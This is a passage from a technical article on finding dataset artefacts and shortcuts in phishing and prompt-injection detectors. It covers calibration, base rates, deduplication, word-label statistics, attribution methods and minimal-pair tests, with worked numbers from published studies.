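Dividing every logit by 2.02 doesn't change any classification at a threshold of 0.5, because each logit keeps its sign. Moving the threshold doesn't help either. The division keeps the messages in the same order, so any threshold on the new scores separates them in the same way as some threshold on the old scores, and the earlier search had already covered all of those.

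Subtracting a large enough constant from every logit would bring such high scores back below the boundary, so Shire and Kim's claim that no order-preserving correction can do this is too strong. But the subtraction would also let through any attack with a lower logit, because an order-preserving correction can't lower the harmless prompts' scores without lowering those of the attacks.

The correction still leaves the scores inaccurate on the stress set. All of these prompts are harmless, so the 32.1% that score 0.9 or more contribute at least 0.29 to the ECE before the correction. Dividing the logits by 2.02 lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.75, so these prompts still contribute at least 0.24. The same-source ECE of 0.005 does not reflect this error.

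The invented classifier with the stamp has scores that are perfectly calibrated on mail from its training sources, so the best T for that mail is 1, and temperature scaling leaves the scores unchanged.

Developers who have labelled mail from the new inbox can fit a more flexible correction. In the earlier table, emails with only the stamp should score 0.4% and those with only the request 10.8%, but the classifier gives the stamped emails the higher score. A correction that preserves this order can at best give both groups 1.0%, their combined share of phishing. The ECE is then zero, but the detector is no better at finding phishing and can no longer tell stamped newsletters from unstamped requests for passwords.

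A correction fitted on one kind of text may still help a little on another. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested this by changing text to capital letters, which raised one model's calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the original text lowered the error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalised text lowered it to 0.116. For a fine-tuned model, the error rose from 0.056 to 0.202, and the two corrections lowered it to 0.160 and 0.091. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error on severely distorted images by up to 0.034.

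A correction can change the ranking of the messages only if it uses information other than the score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that only corrections that also use the input's features meaningfully improve the ranking. In the stamp example, such a correction would have to learn from the new mail that the word carries no information, which is close to retraining the detector.

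### When malicious messages are rare

As the earlier example of 10,000 emails showed, precision drops when malicious messages are rare. With recall R, false-positive rate F and a share p of malicious messages,

precision = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p))

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If half of all mail is malicious, its precision is 99%. If only one message in 1,000 is malicious, then 100,000 messages include 100 malicious ones. The detector catches 95 of them and flags 999 harmless messages, so its precision is about 9%. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate just under 0.1%.

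Shire and Kim made the same calculation for DeBERTa, using its error rates on familiar prompts. Its precision is 89% if 1 prompt in 10 is an attack, 43% if 1 in 100 is, and 7% if 1 in 1,000 is. Precision falls as attacks become rarer even without a shortcut, but a shortcut lowers it further by raising the false-positive rate.

Correcting the scores for the true share of attacks improves their calibration, but it subtracts the same amount from every logit, so their order stays the same. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that several detectors with a high ROC-AUC caught few attacks when the false-positive rate had to be very low. The paper suggests poor calibration as a cause and leaves open whether temperature scaling would help. Temperature scaling can't improve recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because that recall depends only on how attacks rank against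 harmless prompts, and scaling doesn't change the ranking.

### Letting the detector abstain

A system can also decline to decide when its score is near the middle, which researchers call selective classification or abstention. A detector might decide automatically when its score is below 0.1 or above 0.9 and send everything else to a person. On the stress set of harmless prompts, people would then review about 5%, but the detector would still block the 32% that score above 0.9.

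In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five datasets with known spurious correlations. Abstention improved average accuracy on all five, but did much less for the groups that did not fit the correlation. On the celebrity photographs, where few of the blonde people are men, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because the model was wrong more often about that group when it was more confident.

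On CivilComments, where toxicity correlates with mentions of Christianity, abstaining sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy on the worst group. On MultiNLI's sentence pairs, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy on the worst group from 65% to 75%, but raised it on the next-worst group from 77% to 95%.

Uncertain predictions can also cause harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little training data, so if a classifier abstains when it is uncertain, people have to decide more of those groups' cases without its help.

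AURA, the two-stage email detector described earlier, uses uncertainty to decide which emails need more analysis. It never abstains, because every email ends with a label. A random forest first produces a probability p from the email's links, and the system calculates its entropy:

U = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

U is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. AURA accepts the first verdict if U is below 0.50 and p is either below 0.20 or above 0.80. The second condition is redundant, because U is below 0.50 only when p is below about 0.11 or above about 0.89. Otherwise, AURA averages the link score with DistilBERT's score for the text.

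Berjawi and colleagues tested the system and its two parts on familiar mail and on the two unseen collections, one of phishing and one from a spam trap:

| Version | Familiar mail, F1 | Unseen phishing, F1 | Unseen spam, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 0.549 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| Text only | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| Full system | 0.986 | 0.950 | 0.944 |

These figures are labelled macro F1, but on both unseen sets the reported precision is below the recall. When the classes are equal in size and accuracy is this high, macro precision can't be lower than macro recall. The figures are probably F1 for malicious mail alone, in which case flagging every email would score 0.67 on the unseen sets, still far below AURA's scores.

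However, the unseen sets share a source with the training data. Both take all their harmless mail from Enron, as does TREC 2005, one of the eight training collections, so a detector that recognised Enron's mail would have an advantage on both. The malicious mail did come from other sources, and the system's F1 on phishing fell from 0.979 for 2017 to 0.925 for 2025.

AURA sent 77% of the phishing set and 45% of the spam-trap set to the second stage. Berjawi and colleagues credit this selective routing for the gain over text alone, but they did not test a version that always combines both scores, which might do as well. They also do not report how often the early verdicts were right, which one would need to know to judge the uncertainty check. The link classifier alone classified the other 55% of the spam-trap set, although its F1 on the whole set was only 0.334.

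The check can't detect a shortcut that makes the classifier confident, because U depends only on p. If the classifier with the stamp used the same rule, a harmless email with only the stamp would have a score of 0.974 and a U of 0.17, so the system would wrongly label it phishing without further analysis. An email that asks for login details but has no stamp would have a score of 0.548 and a U of 0.99, so the system would analyze it further.

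AURA's first stage classifies links rather than text, but its training data could also contain artefacts. Many of its harmless links came from Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and other well-known websites, while the phishing links came from lists of reported attacks. If the random forest learned to associate unfamiliar domains with phishing, it could confidently flag a link to Tom's print shop before DistilBERT had processed the invoice. Berjawi and colleagues warn of the reverse case, in which an attacker designs a link to look safe so that the system accepts the email without checking its text.

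Human review has the same weakness if reviewers see only uncertain messages. They never see the classifier's confident mistakes, so they can't correct those labels for the next round of training. Operators can avoid this by also sending reviewers a random sample of confident verdicts. If 1 in 50 of those verdicts is wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

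## How can artefacts be found in the data before a model is trained?

Many artefacts are visible in the training data, so a developer can find them earlier than by reviewing a random sample of confident verdicts, which requires a detector already in use. The checks use a few counts and some simple classifiers, and their order matters because duplicate messages, for example, distort word statistics.

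Security papers often have problems that such checks would reveal. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from four leading conferences and found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of them. In 73% they found data snooping, which means training with information that would not be available in practice, such as test messages. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems that Arp and colleagues found. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models from 2023 and 2024. They judged that data leakage affected or probably affected 65% of them, and spurious correlations 31%.

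The reviewers gave the label "likely present" to 17 of the 22 papers counted in the 31%, which means that they had no explicit evidence for those papers. Without those 17, the figure is 7%, so the 31% may not be a rise from the 20% that Arp and colleagues found. Neither review concentrated on email, so the rates for phishing detectors could be quite different.

### Counting sources and dates

The simplest check is to count the malicious and harmless messages from each source, and then from each month or year. This requires a record of where and when each message originated. Mendes and colleagues kept the source, the date, and the sender's and receiver's domains for the emails in their corpus, but some datasets on sharing sites list no source.

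In the worst case, each source supplies only one class. *Catching the Phish* (2019) evaluated a neural classifier on two such datasets. One combined 6,951 harmless emails from SpamAssassin with 4,572 phishing emails from Nazario, and the other combined 10,000 harmless emails from Enron with 9,962 phishing emails from Nazario. The researchers sorted each class by date separately so that they could train on earlier mail and test on later mail. This keeps future mail out of training but can't remove a gap in dates between the classes. Enron collapsed in 2001, while *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* dates its Nazario phishing from 2004 onwards, so the year alone could separate Enron's mail from the phishing.

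When a dataset combines many sources, it helps to calculate the accuracy of a rule that labels each message with its source's more common class. The table shows this calculation for the prompts that Fomin collected from 17 sources. The last column is not from the paper.

| Sources that contain | Number of sources | Prompts | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only malicious prompts | 6 | 23,120 | 100% |
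| Only harmless prompts | 5 | 40,921 | 100% |
| Both | 6 | 40,992 | 74% |
| **All** | **17** | **105,033** | **90%** |

Always answering "harmless" would be right 53% of the time, so recognising sources alone could add up to 37 percentage points to a model's accuracy. The same calculation gave only 59% for the six email collections in the popular Kaggle file, but the merged Enron-Spam was counted as one source. The table should therefore use the smallest recorded unit, such as a mailbox, a mailing list or a spam trap.

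Arp and colleagues give an example from Android malware. About 80% of the apps in a large public archive come from Google's store, but about 70% of apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app markets. A developer who samples both classes without checking where the apps come from will get mostly Google store apps in the harmless class and mostly Chinese market apps in the malware class.

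To measure the effect, they trained two kinds of detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese markets, then repeated this with malware from Google's store. Recall fell from 96% to 85% for one kind and from 88% to 73% for the other, while accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points. Malware that got into Google's store may also be harder to detect, which would explain part of the drop in recall. But the address "play.google.com" was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the apps' origin clearly affected the results.

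### Finding duplicates

Developers should look for duplicates before splitting the data. To find exact duplicates, they standardise each text, for instance by removing extra spaces, and compute its hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. Mendes and colleagues merged five email collections and removed duplicates and empty messages, which reduced the number of emails by 38%, from 220,932 to 135,894.

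Changing one name in a message changes its hash, so near duplicates need a measure of similarity. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline* uses Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pieces that two messages share by the number of different pieces in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Its developers treated messages as near duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.80 and kept the longest message of each group. Suppose the pieces are words and two emails have 50 different words each. The emails count as near duplicates if they share 45 words, which gives a similarity of 45/55, or 0.82, but not if they share 44, which gives 44/56, or 0.79.

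The same threshold is much stricter if the pieces are sequences of three words. An email of 50 words has 48 such sequences. Changing a name and an order number in the middle changes six of them, which lowers the similarity to 42/54, or 0.78, although the two emails share 48 of their 50 words. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers report which pieces they compared.

Checking every pair among 220,932 emails would take about 24 billion comparisons. MinHash reduces the work. It assigns a random number to every possible piece and keeps only the lowest number in each email. The probability that two emails have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with, say, 100 sets of random numbers gives each email a short list, and the share of positions where two lists match is a good estimate of the similarity. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups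 emails whose lists partly match, and only emails in the same group need comparing.

If the similarity threshold for removing near duplicates is too high, copies of one template remain in both the training and the test data. If it is too low, the procedure merges different emails that share a long legal notice. It may also delete a harmless email that differs from a phishing email only in what it asks for, which is one of the most useful training examples. People should check near duplicates with opposite labels by hand, because they are either labelling errors or minimal pairs worth keeping.

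The hybrid pipeline's data split also kept whole campaigns together. Messages with the same subject and the same first hundred characters counted as one campaign. A personalised greeting such as "Dear Ana" could make each copy of a message count as a separate campaign, although the earlier search for near duplicates should have removed most of those copies.

Criminals build many phishing sites from the same kit, and usually nobody knows which sites share one. *PhreshPhish* (2025) therefore removes any test page that is too similar to a training page. But repeated pages can remain in the training data, where they give one kit extra weight.

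The word "deduplicated" can also be misleading. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026), which studies detectors of passwords and keys left in program code, uses it for a dataset that keeps one copy of each exact duplicate but all the near duplicates.

In an experiment on detecting vulnerable code, Evertz and colleagues found that adding 20% of the test data to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. The gain grew almost linearly with the amount of test data leaked.

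Duplicates can also affect cross-dataset tests. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them shared between harmless-only sources. Leaving out one dataset at a time does not eliminate this leak, although Fomin suggests it does, because the other copy of a shared prompt is still in the training data. The false-positive rates measured on "unseen" harmless datasets may therefore be slightly too low.

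A test without repeats can underestimate a filter's usefulness, because real campaigns reuse templates and recognising the second copy helps. Developers can report separate scores for repeated and new campaigns.

### Ranking words by their link to the label

Once the duplicates are gone, developers can rank every word by how strongly it is linked to the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistic for this:

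z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of emails that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those emails that are phishing, and p is the share expected if the word had no link to the label. In balanced data, p is 0.5. If a word occurs in 200 emails and 190 of them are phishing, p̂ is 0.95, so z is 0.45/0.0354, or about 12.7. A word with no link to the label would rarely have a z above 3.

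With a large vocabulary, however, some words will get high values by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01, at which about 280 would pass even if none were really linked to the label. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the threshold for z to about 5. In balanced data, a word that occurs in n emails, all of them phishing, has a z of √n, so it must occur in about 25 emails to pass.

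Earlier studies often ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of p̂/p. In balanced data, this depends only on the share of phishing and ignores the number of emails:

| Word occurs in | Share that is phishing | PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 emails | 100% | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| 200 emails | 95% | 0.93 | 12.7 |
| 8,000 emails | 60% | 0.26 | 17.9 |

PMI ranks the rarest word first, although five emails are very little evidence. But z measures only how certain the link is, not how strong. On its own, the word in 8,000 emails would add only 0.41 to the logit, while the word in 200 would add 2.94. Developers should look at both z and the share.

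Weak links between words and labels can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues studied SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The words with the highest z for "neither" were "for" and "to". Given single words as input, a trained model assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The researchers acknowledge that a model may treat words differently in real sentences.

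The expected share p has to match the class balance of the data. In the SMS Spam Collection, 13% of messages are spam, so a word found in 200 messages, half of them spam, has a z of about 15. In balanced data, the same counts would give a z of 0.

The statistic also assumes that the emails are independent, so removing duplicates comes first. If the 190 phishing emails in the example are copies of one template, removing the copies leaves one phishing email and ten harmless ones. The word's z then falls from 12.7 to −2.7, and the word changes from an apparent sign of phishing to weak evidence that an email is harmless.

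### Should any single word settle the label?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label. In their example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in negative ones. They call every such correlation spurious, including those that would hold in a random sample of real reviews.

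They also show how a small bias in collecting data creates such correlations. Suppose a word is equally common in phishing and ham, but the person compiling the data rejects a fraction r of the harmless emails that contain it, perhaps because they look suspicious, and picks new emails instead. Among emails with the word, the share of phishing becomes

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is 67%, and the word reaches the threshold once about 220 emails contain it. If r is 0.1, the share is 53%, and about 8,900 emails must contain the word before it reaches the threshold. Collecting more mail in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it.

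The argument is less convincing for a phishing detector, whose purpose is to catch phishing, not to understand English. An attacker who wants a password usually has to ask for it, so "password" should be more common in phishing than in legitimate email almost anywhere. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. They also exempt some word pairs in a grammar task because the rules of English nearly determine the answer.

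A high z therefore justifies examining a word but not deleting it. A useful follow-up is to calculate z separately within each source that has both classes. "Password" should be associated with phishing in most of these sources, while "houston" would probably be associated with ham only in those that contain Enron's mail. This comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations if all the sources share a bias.

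The same ranking works for features other than words, such as message length, HTML tags and spacing. Placeholders are also worth ranking, because Das and colleagues warn that Enron and SpamAssassin contain some obfuscated addresses and domains. In a dataset of program code, Arp and colleagues found that 32-character memory buffers occurred 116 times, 115 of them in code labelled as safe. About 74% of all samples had that label, which gives a z of about 6.

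Fields with many different values, such as dates or server names, need another measure. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, rank the fields of encrypted network traffic by adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

I is the mutual information between field X and label Y, H is entropy, and E[I] is the mutual information expected if the labels are shuffled. Suppose each of 10,000 emails, half of them phishing, has a unique message number. The number identifies the email and hence its label, so I is 1 bit, the maximum. But I would also be 1 bit with shuffled labels, so the AMI is zero, as it should be for a field that is useless on new mail.

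Wang and colleagues say that a shortcut must be linked to the label, and that a high rank is therefore necessary but not sufficient. This is true only of single features. Suppose phishing always has either a footer or fixed line breaks, but not both, while ham has both or neither, and each mark occurs in half of each class. Neither mark alone is linked to the label, but together they determine it, and a neural network could learn the combination.

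### Training on input that should not be enough

A simple classifier can find such combinations. Research on language inference, the type of task in SNLI, popularised the idea of training one on deliberately incomplete input. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues showed that a model could often predict how two sentences were related from the second one alone. The relation depends on both sentences, so the model must have used regularities in how people wrote the second.

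Developers can train a classifier on some of the emails using only the date, the recipient's domain, or the first few words as input. They then test it on held-out mail from the same sources and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the more common answer. If a date-only classifier is right 95% of the time in balanced data, the two classes come from different periods.

The test is most informative when even an expert could not classify a message from the input alone. Headers are a less clear case than dates because a forged sender is a real sign of phishing, so a headers-only classifier should beat chance. The first few words are also ambiguous, since "Dear customer" is weak but real evidence. In such cases, developers need to examine which features the classifier used.

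In one of two similar experiments, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a neural network system for detecting network attacks, with a simple rule. Kitsune uses 115 features of each packet, while the rule only counts packets in ten-second windows and flags unusual numbers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The recorded attack changed the traffic conspicuously, and all harmless activity seemed to stop when it began. They do not claim that the rule would work on a real network. But if one number is enough to solve the test, a high score is weak evidence that the larger system has learned anything more.

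The other experiment used the code dataset with the suspicious buffer sizes. A published detector cut each sample to 50 tokens and replaced numbers with generic labels, so in some cases nobody could tell from the remaining code whether it was vulnerable. The detector still had a ROC-AUC of 0.984, and a linear model that used only short word sequences did slightly better. Evertz and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, which still had top scores on vulnerability benchmarks after researchers removed the structure of the code.

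Poor performance by a classifier that sees only part of each message does not show that the data is free of artefacts. The date, the headers and the opening words may each be uninformative while the last line contains an artefact. An artefact could also depend on a mismatch between two parts, such as a header from 2001 above a text that mentions 2005.

### Predicting the source

The last check is a dataset-identity classifier, which is trained on the same messages but predicts their source. It needs at least two sources, and its accuracy needs to be compared with that of always guessing the largest one. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan's classifiers identified the source of 97% to 98% of emails in six collections, and Fomin's classifier reached 96.6% on prompts.

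Part of such a score may come from real signs of a threat. If one collection is all phishing and another is all harmless email, a classifier can separate them by detecting phishing. Developers can avoid this by training one identity classifier on harmless messages only and another on malicious messages only. If the first can still identify which collection a harmless email came from, it must be using topic, style or traces of processing.

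Even then, an identity classifier's high accuracy shows only that a shortcut is available. Suppose two companies each supply 1,000 phishing and 1,000 harmless emails, and every email has its company's name in the footer. The classifier would identify the company every time, but the name would not help to predict the label. It would help only if the companies supplied different shares of phishing, which the table of sources and labels measures. By that measure, the prompts are much riskier than the six email collections (90% compared with 59%), although their identity classifiers did about equally well.

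Low accuracy is more reassuring, but only if the identity classifier is at least as powerful as the planned detector and gets the same input.

If every source has only one class, analysis cannot fully separate source from label. The developer then needs harmless mail from the sources of the phishing, or phishing from the sources of the harmless mail.

Whether a model takes a shortcut also depends on what else it can learn. Arp and colleagues studied programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, using entries from a programming competition. Many contestants had pasted their own template into every entry, often without using it. When the researchers removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two published methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The data contained enough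 other evidence of each author's style, but the original models had relied heavily on the templates.

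## How can one show that a trained model relies on an artefact?

Developers can test whether a model relies on a feature by deleting it from the test messages and measuring the change in accuracy, as Arp and colleagues did with the pasted code templates. But an email has hundreds of features, so developers usually begin by estimating which words contributed most to the model's score.

### Dividing a score among the words

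For a classifier like the one that flagged Tom's invoice, anyone can calculate each word's contribution from its weight. A neural network has no single weight for each word, so developers use attribution methods, which divide the output among the parts of the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, SHAP. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together, with the words as the players and the score as the payout.

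The invented classifier with a stamp and a request for login details can serve as an example, with the word "EXTERNAL" as the stamp and the word "password" as the request:

| Words in the email | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.158 | 0.041 |
| "password" | 0.192 | 0.548 |
| "EXTERNAL" | 3.635 | 0.974 |
| Both | 6.985 | 0.999 |

Adding "EXTERNAL" to an email that contains neither "EXTERNAL" nor "password" raises the score by 0.933, but adding it to an email that already contains "password" raises it by only 0.451. The Shapley value of "EXTERNAL" is the average of the two increases, 0.692. For "password", the corresponding increases are 0.507 and 0.025, so its value is 0.266. The two values add up to 0.958, the difference in score between an email with both words and an email with neither.

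With M words, the Shapley value of word i averages its effect over every order in which the words could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other words, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. An email of 50 words has about 10¹⁵ such sets, so practical versions of SHAP sample them or group neighbouring words.

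*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method deletes random sets of words from a message and has the classifier score each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and presents the linear model's weights as the explanation.

A third method uses gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the input changes very slightly. A plain gradient is of little use for a confident prediction because the sigmoid is so flat there. At a score of 0.5, a tiny increase in the logit raises the score by a quarter as much, but at 0.999 it raises the score by only a thousandth as much. Integrated gradients, the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoid this by starting from a neutral baseline x′, such as a vector of zeros, and adding up the gradients on a straight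 path to the real input x:

contributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

If the baseline is an email with neither word, this gives "EXTERNAL" 0.64 and "password" 0.32, compared with Shapley values of 0.69 and 0.27. Both calculations are exact and add up to the same total, but they average over different intermediate inputs. If developers attribute the logit instead of the score, the two methods agree on 6.79 and 3.35, because the logit in this classifier is a plain sum. In a neural network, words also interact within the logit, so the methods can disagree there too.

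A word's measured contribution also depends on what the email is compared with. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives each feature a contribution equal to its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. "EXTERNAL" added 4.85 to the logit of Tom's email compared with the same email without the word. Half the training emails contain the word, so its contribution compared with the average training email is 2.43.

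### From attribution to suspicion

Attribution can reveal an artefact that is not apparent from a model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. The attribution method LIME showed that the classifier relied on message-header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. In a similar example, *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) interprets a LIME weight of 0.15 on "Posting" to mean that deleting the word would lower the score for atheism from 0.58 to 0.43.

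The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, where its accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing. A second version, trained without many of the suspect words, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). LIME gave the researchers reason to suspect an artefact, but most of the evidence came from retraining the classifier and testing it on text from a new source.

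Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue, compared with 25 afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. An odd pattern of spaces or line breaks would be harder to notice than snow, even with the right parts highlighted.

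A high attribution does not show that a word's link to the label is spurious. In the example, "password" also gets a substantial share of the score, and it is a real sign of phishing. The methods also test the model on unrealistic text. LIME removes words at random, and common versions of SHAP assume that features are independent, so they may combine a stamp with features that never occur in stamped mail. The model may treat such text differently from real email.

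Attributions to single words are even harder to interpret when the suspected artefact is a style. Based on SHAP alone, Bobe and colleagues called their Gemma model's bias towards formal style the "direct cause" of its errors. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* more cautiously treats LIME, SHAP and attention patterns as supporting evidence rather than proof of how a model reaches its predictions.

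### Do the methods agree?

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six attribution methods on four neural detectors. The methods' top ten features differed considerably, and on a detector of vulnerable code every method produced a different top ten. None of the detectors handled email, but the problems the paper reports could affect any text classifier.

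Some methods did not even agree with themselves. The researchers ran each method three times on the same inputs and measured what share of the top features two runs had in common:

| Detector | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, from app properties | 0.48 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Malicious PDF files | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, from program code | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
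| Vulnerable source code | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The third row is an extreme case because it compares the top 50 features of programs that can have hundreds of thousands of instructions. LIME used only 500 damaged copies per explanation, and more copies would make its results steadier. Integrated gradients involve no random sampling, so they always give the same answer, whether or not it is right.

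Warnecke and colleagues tested the accuracy of each explanation method by deleting the features it ranked highest, one after another, and measuring how fast the detector's score fell. Integrated gradients did best on three of the four detectors, and LIME did very slightly better on the fourth. For developers who have access to the network, they recommend integrated gradients or a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation. They also found suspected artefacts in all four tasks, such as the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF.

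*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) applied three methods to a short phishing email that DistilBERT had scored at 0.99. LIME scored the words "team", "to" and "actions" as evidence against phishing, while integrated gradients scored all three as evidence for it. The comparison covers only one email and includes no formal measure of agreement, but it would have given a developer two opposite answers about the effect of "team".

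A high score can hide a word's effect, as it probably did in the same email. LIME gave "your" the largest weight, but it was only 0.05. After Sajad U P deleted "security" and misspelled a few other words, the score fell to 0.96 and the weight of "your" rose to 0.41. The original email probably had so much evidence of phishing that its score stayed near 1 in most of LIME's damaged copies, whether or not they included "your". The rise in weight therefore probably doesn't mean that the word became eight times as important to the network.

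### Does a feature's importance carry over?

A feature that is a real sign of phishing should usually indicate phishing in different datasets. Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024), in *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?*, tested this on two datasets with over 108,000 web addresses in total. The datasets share 20 features, such as domain name length. Using only these, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was 92% accurate on the first dataset and 93% on the second.

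A model trained on the first dataset was 51% accurate on the second, which is about chance because that test set is almost evenly split. A model trained on the second dataset was 59% accurate on the first, which is worse than the 65% it would get by labelling every address harmless.

SHAP showed that some features had opposite effects in the two datasets. Short domain names counted towards phishing in the first dataset, while long ones did in the second. A feature that records whether Google has indexed the address also reversed. This may be because a 1 means "indexed" in one dataset and "not indexed" in the other. Mia and colleagues do not suggest this, but they did find that the feature's values were distributed very differently. The feature also had the largest average effect when they tested the second dataset's model on the first. If the coding differs, part of the collapse comes from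 a mismatch that a developer could fix in one line of code.

The researchers also report a reversal for the number of slashes, based on average contributions in models that used all available features. In the models that used only the 20 shared features, more slashes counted towards phishing in both datasets. Whether a feature seems to carry over from one dataset to the other can therefore depend on which other features the model uses.

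### Changing one thing at a time

Developers can use minimal pairs to test directly whether a classifier relies on a suspected artefact. A minimal pair is two versions of a message that differ in only one feature. If the classifier scores the two versions differently, the feature that differs must be the cause. But inserting any word also lengthens the message and shifts every later word, and this may affect a neural classifier's score. The experiment therefore needs a control word with the same position and format as the suspect word, and about the same length and rarity, but no link to the label in the training data.

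Suppose developers suspect that a neural detector relies on the word "EXTERNAL". They take four emails that don't contain it and make two copies of each, one starting with "EXTERNAL" and the other with "ARCHIVED". The table shows invented logits, with scores in brackets. The last two columns compare the two copies.

| Email | Original | With "ARCHIVED" | With "EXTERNAL" | Difference in logit | Difference in score |
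|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's meeting note | −5.0 (0.007) | −4.8 (0.008) | −1.0 (0.269) | 3.8 | 0.261 |
| Supplier's invoice | −1.5 (0.182) | −1.3 (0.214) | 2.5 (0.924) | 3.8 | 0.710 |
| Genuine password reminder | 3.0 (0.953) | 3.2 (0.961) | 7.0 (0.999) | 3.8 | 0.038 |
| Phishing email | 6.0 (0.998) | 6.2 (0.998) | 10.0 (1.000) | 3.8 | 0.002 |

The suspect word multiplies the odds of "malicious" by about 45 in every email, after allowing for the control. A developer who tested only phishing emails and recorded only scores would see the score change by only 0.002 and conclude that the word hardly matters. Some detectors report only a score, which developers can convert back to a logit unless the detector rounds too much. For example, a score printed as 1.000 could mean any logit above about 7.6.

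Counting how many decisions change also helps. At a threshold of 0.5, the word changes only the invoice's classification. The meeting note's logit rises just as much, but its score stays below the threshold.

In a real network, the effect would vary from one email to the next, so developers need many pairs. If the differences in logit have a standard deviation of 1.5, developers can estimate the average difference to within about 0.3 from 100 pairs. Several control words are safer than one, because a single control might have an effect of its own.

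Developers can also delete the suspect word from emails that already contain it, to test whether those emails got their high scores because of the word. Inserting the word shows only that it can raise a score. Deletion can leave a broken sentence, as it did when Li and colleagues removed attack words from harmless prompts. Replacing the word with a neutral mask marker keeps the length the same, but a detector that has never seen the marker may react to it. Developers can measure that reaction by masking a control word in the same emails.

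Some artefacts need other kinds of pairs. To test whether a model relies on Enron-Spam's odd spacing, developers can put spaces around the punctuation in ordinary emails. As a control, they could double the spaces between some words. Style is harder to test, because making an email more formal usually also changes its length and vocabulary. One possible control is a rewrite of the same length that keeps the original tone.

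Bobe and colleagues used minimal pairs to study attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which words influence each other. They added a generic greeting, a suspicious link or urgent language to a legitimate email and compared the attention patterns. One head began to connect "Dear Valued Customer" with "Action Required" in the subject line, and another connected the word "here" with a numerical web address. The second result shows only that editing the email changed the head's attention, although the researchers describe it as a direct causal link between a model component and a security feature. To show that the head affects the verdict, they would have to switch it off and see whether the score changes, then do the same with other heads as a control.

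Even a well-controlled pair proves only that the classifier responds to the word. Developers still need word counts from several sources to show that the word's link to the label is spurious, and tests on new mail to count the mistakes it causes.

### Leaving out one prompt dataset at a time

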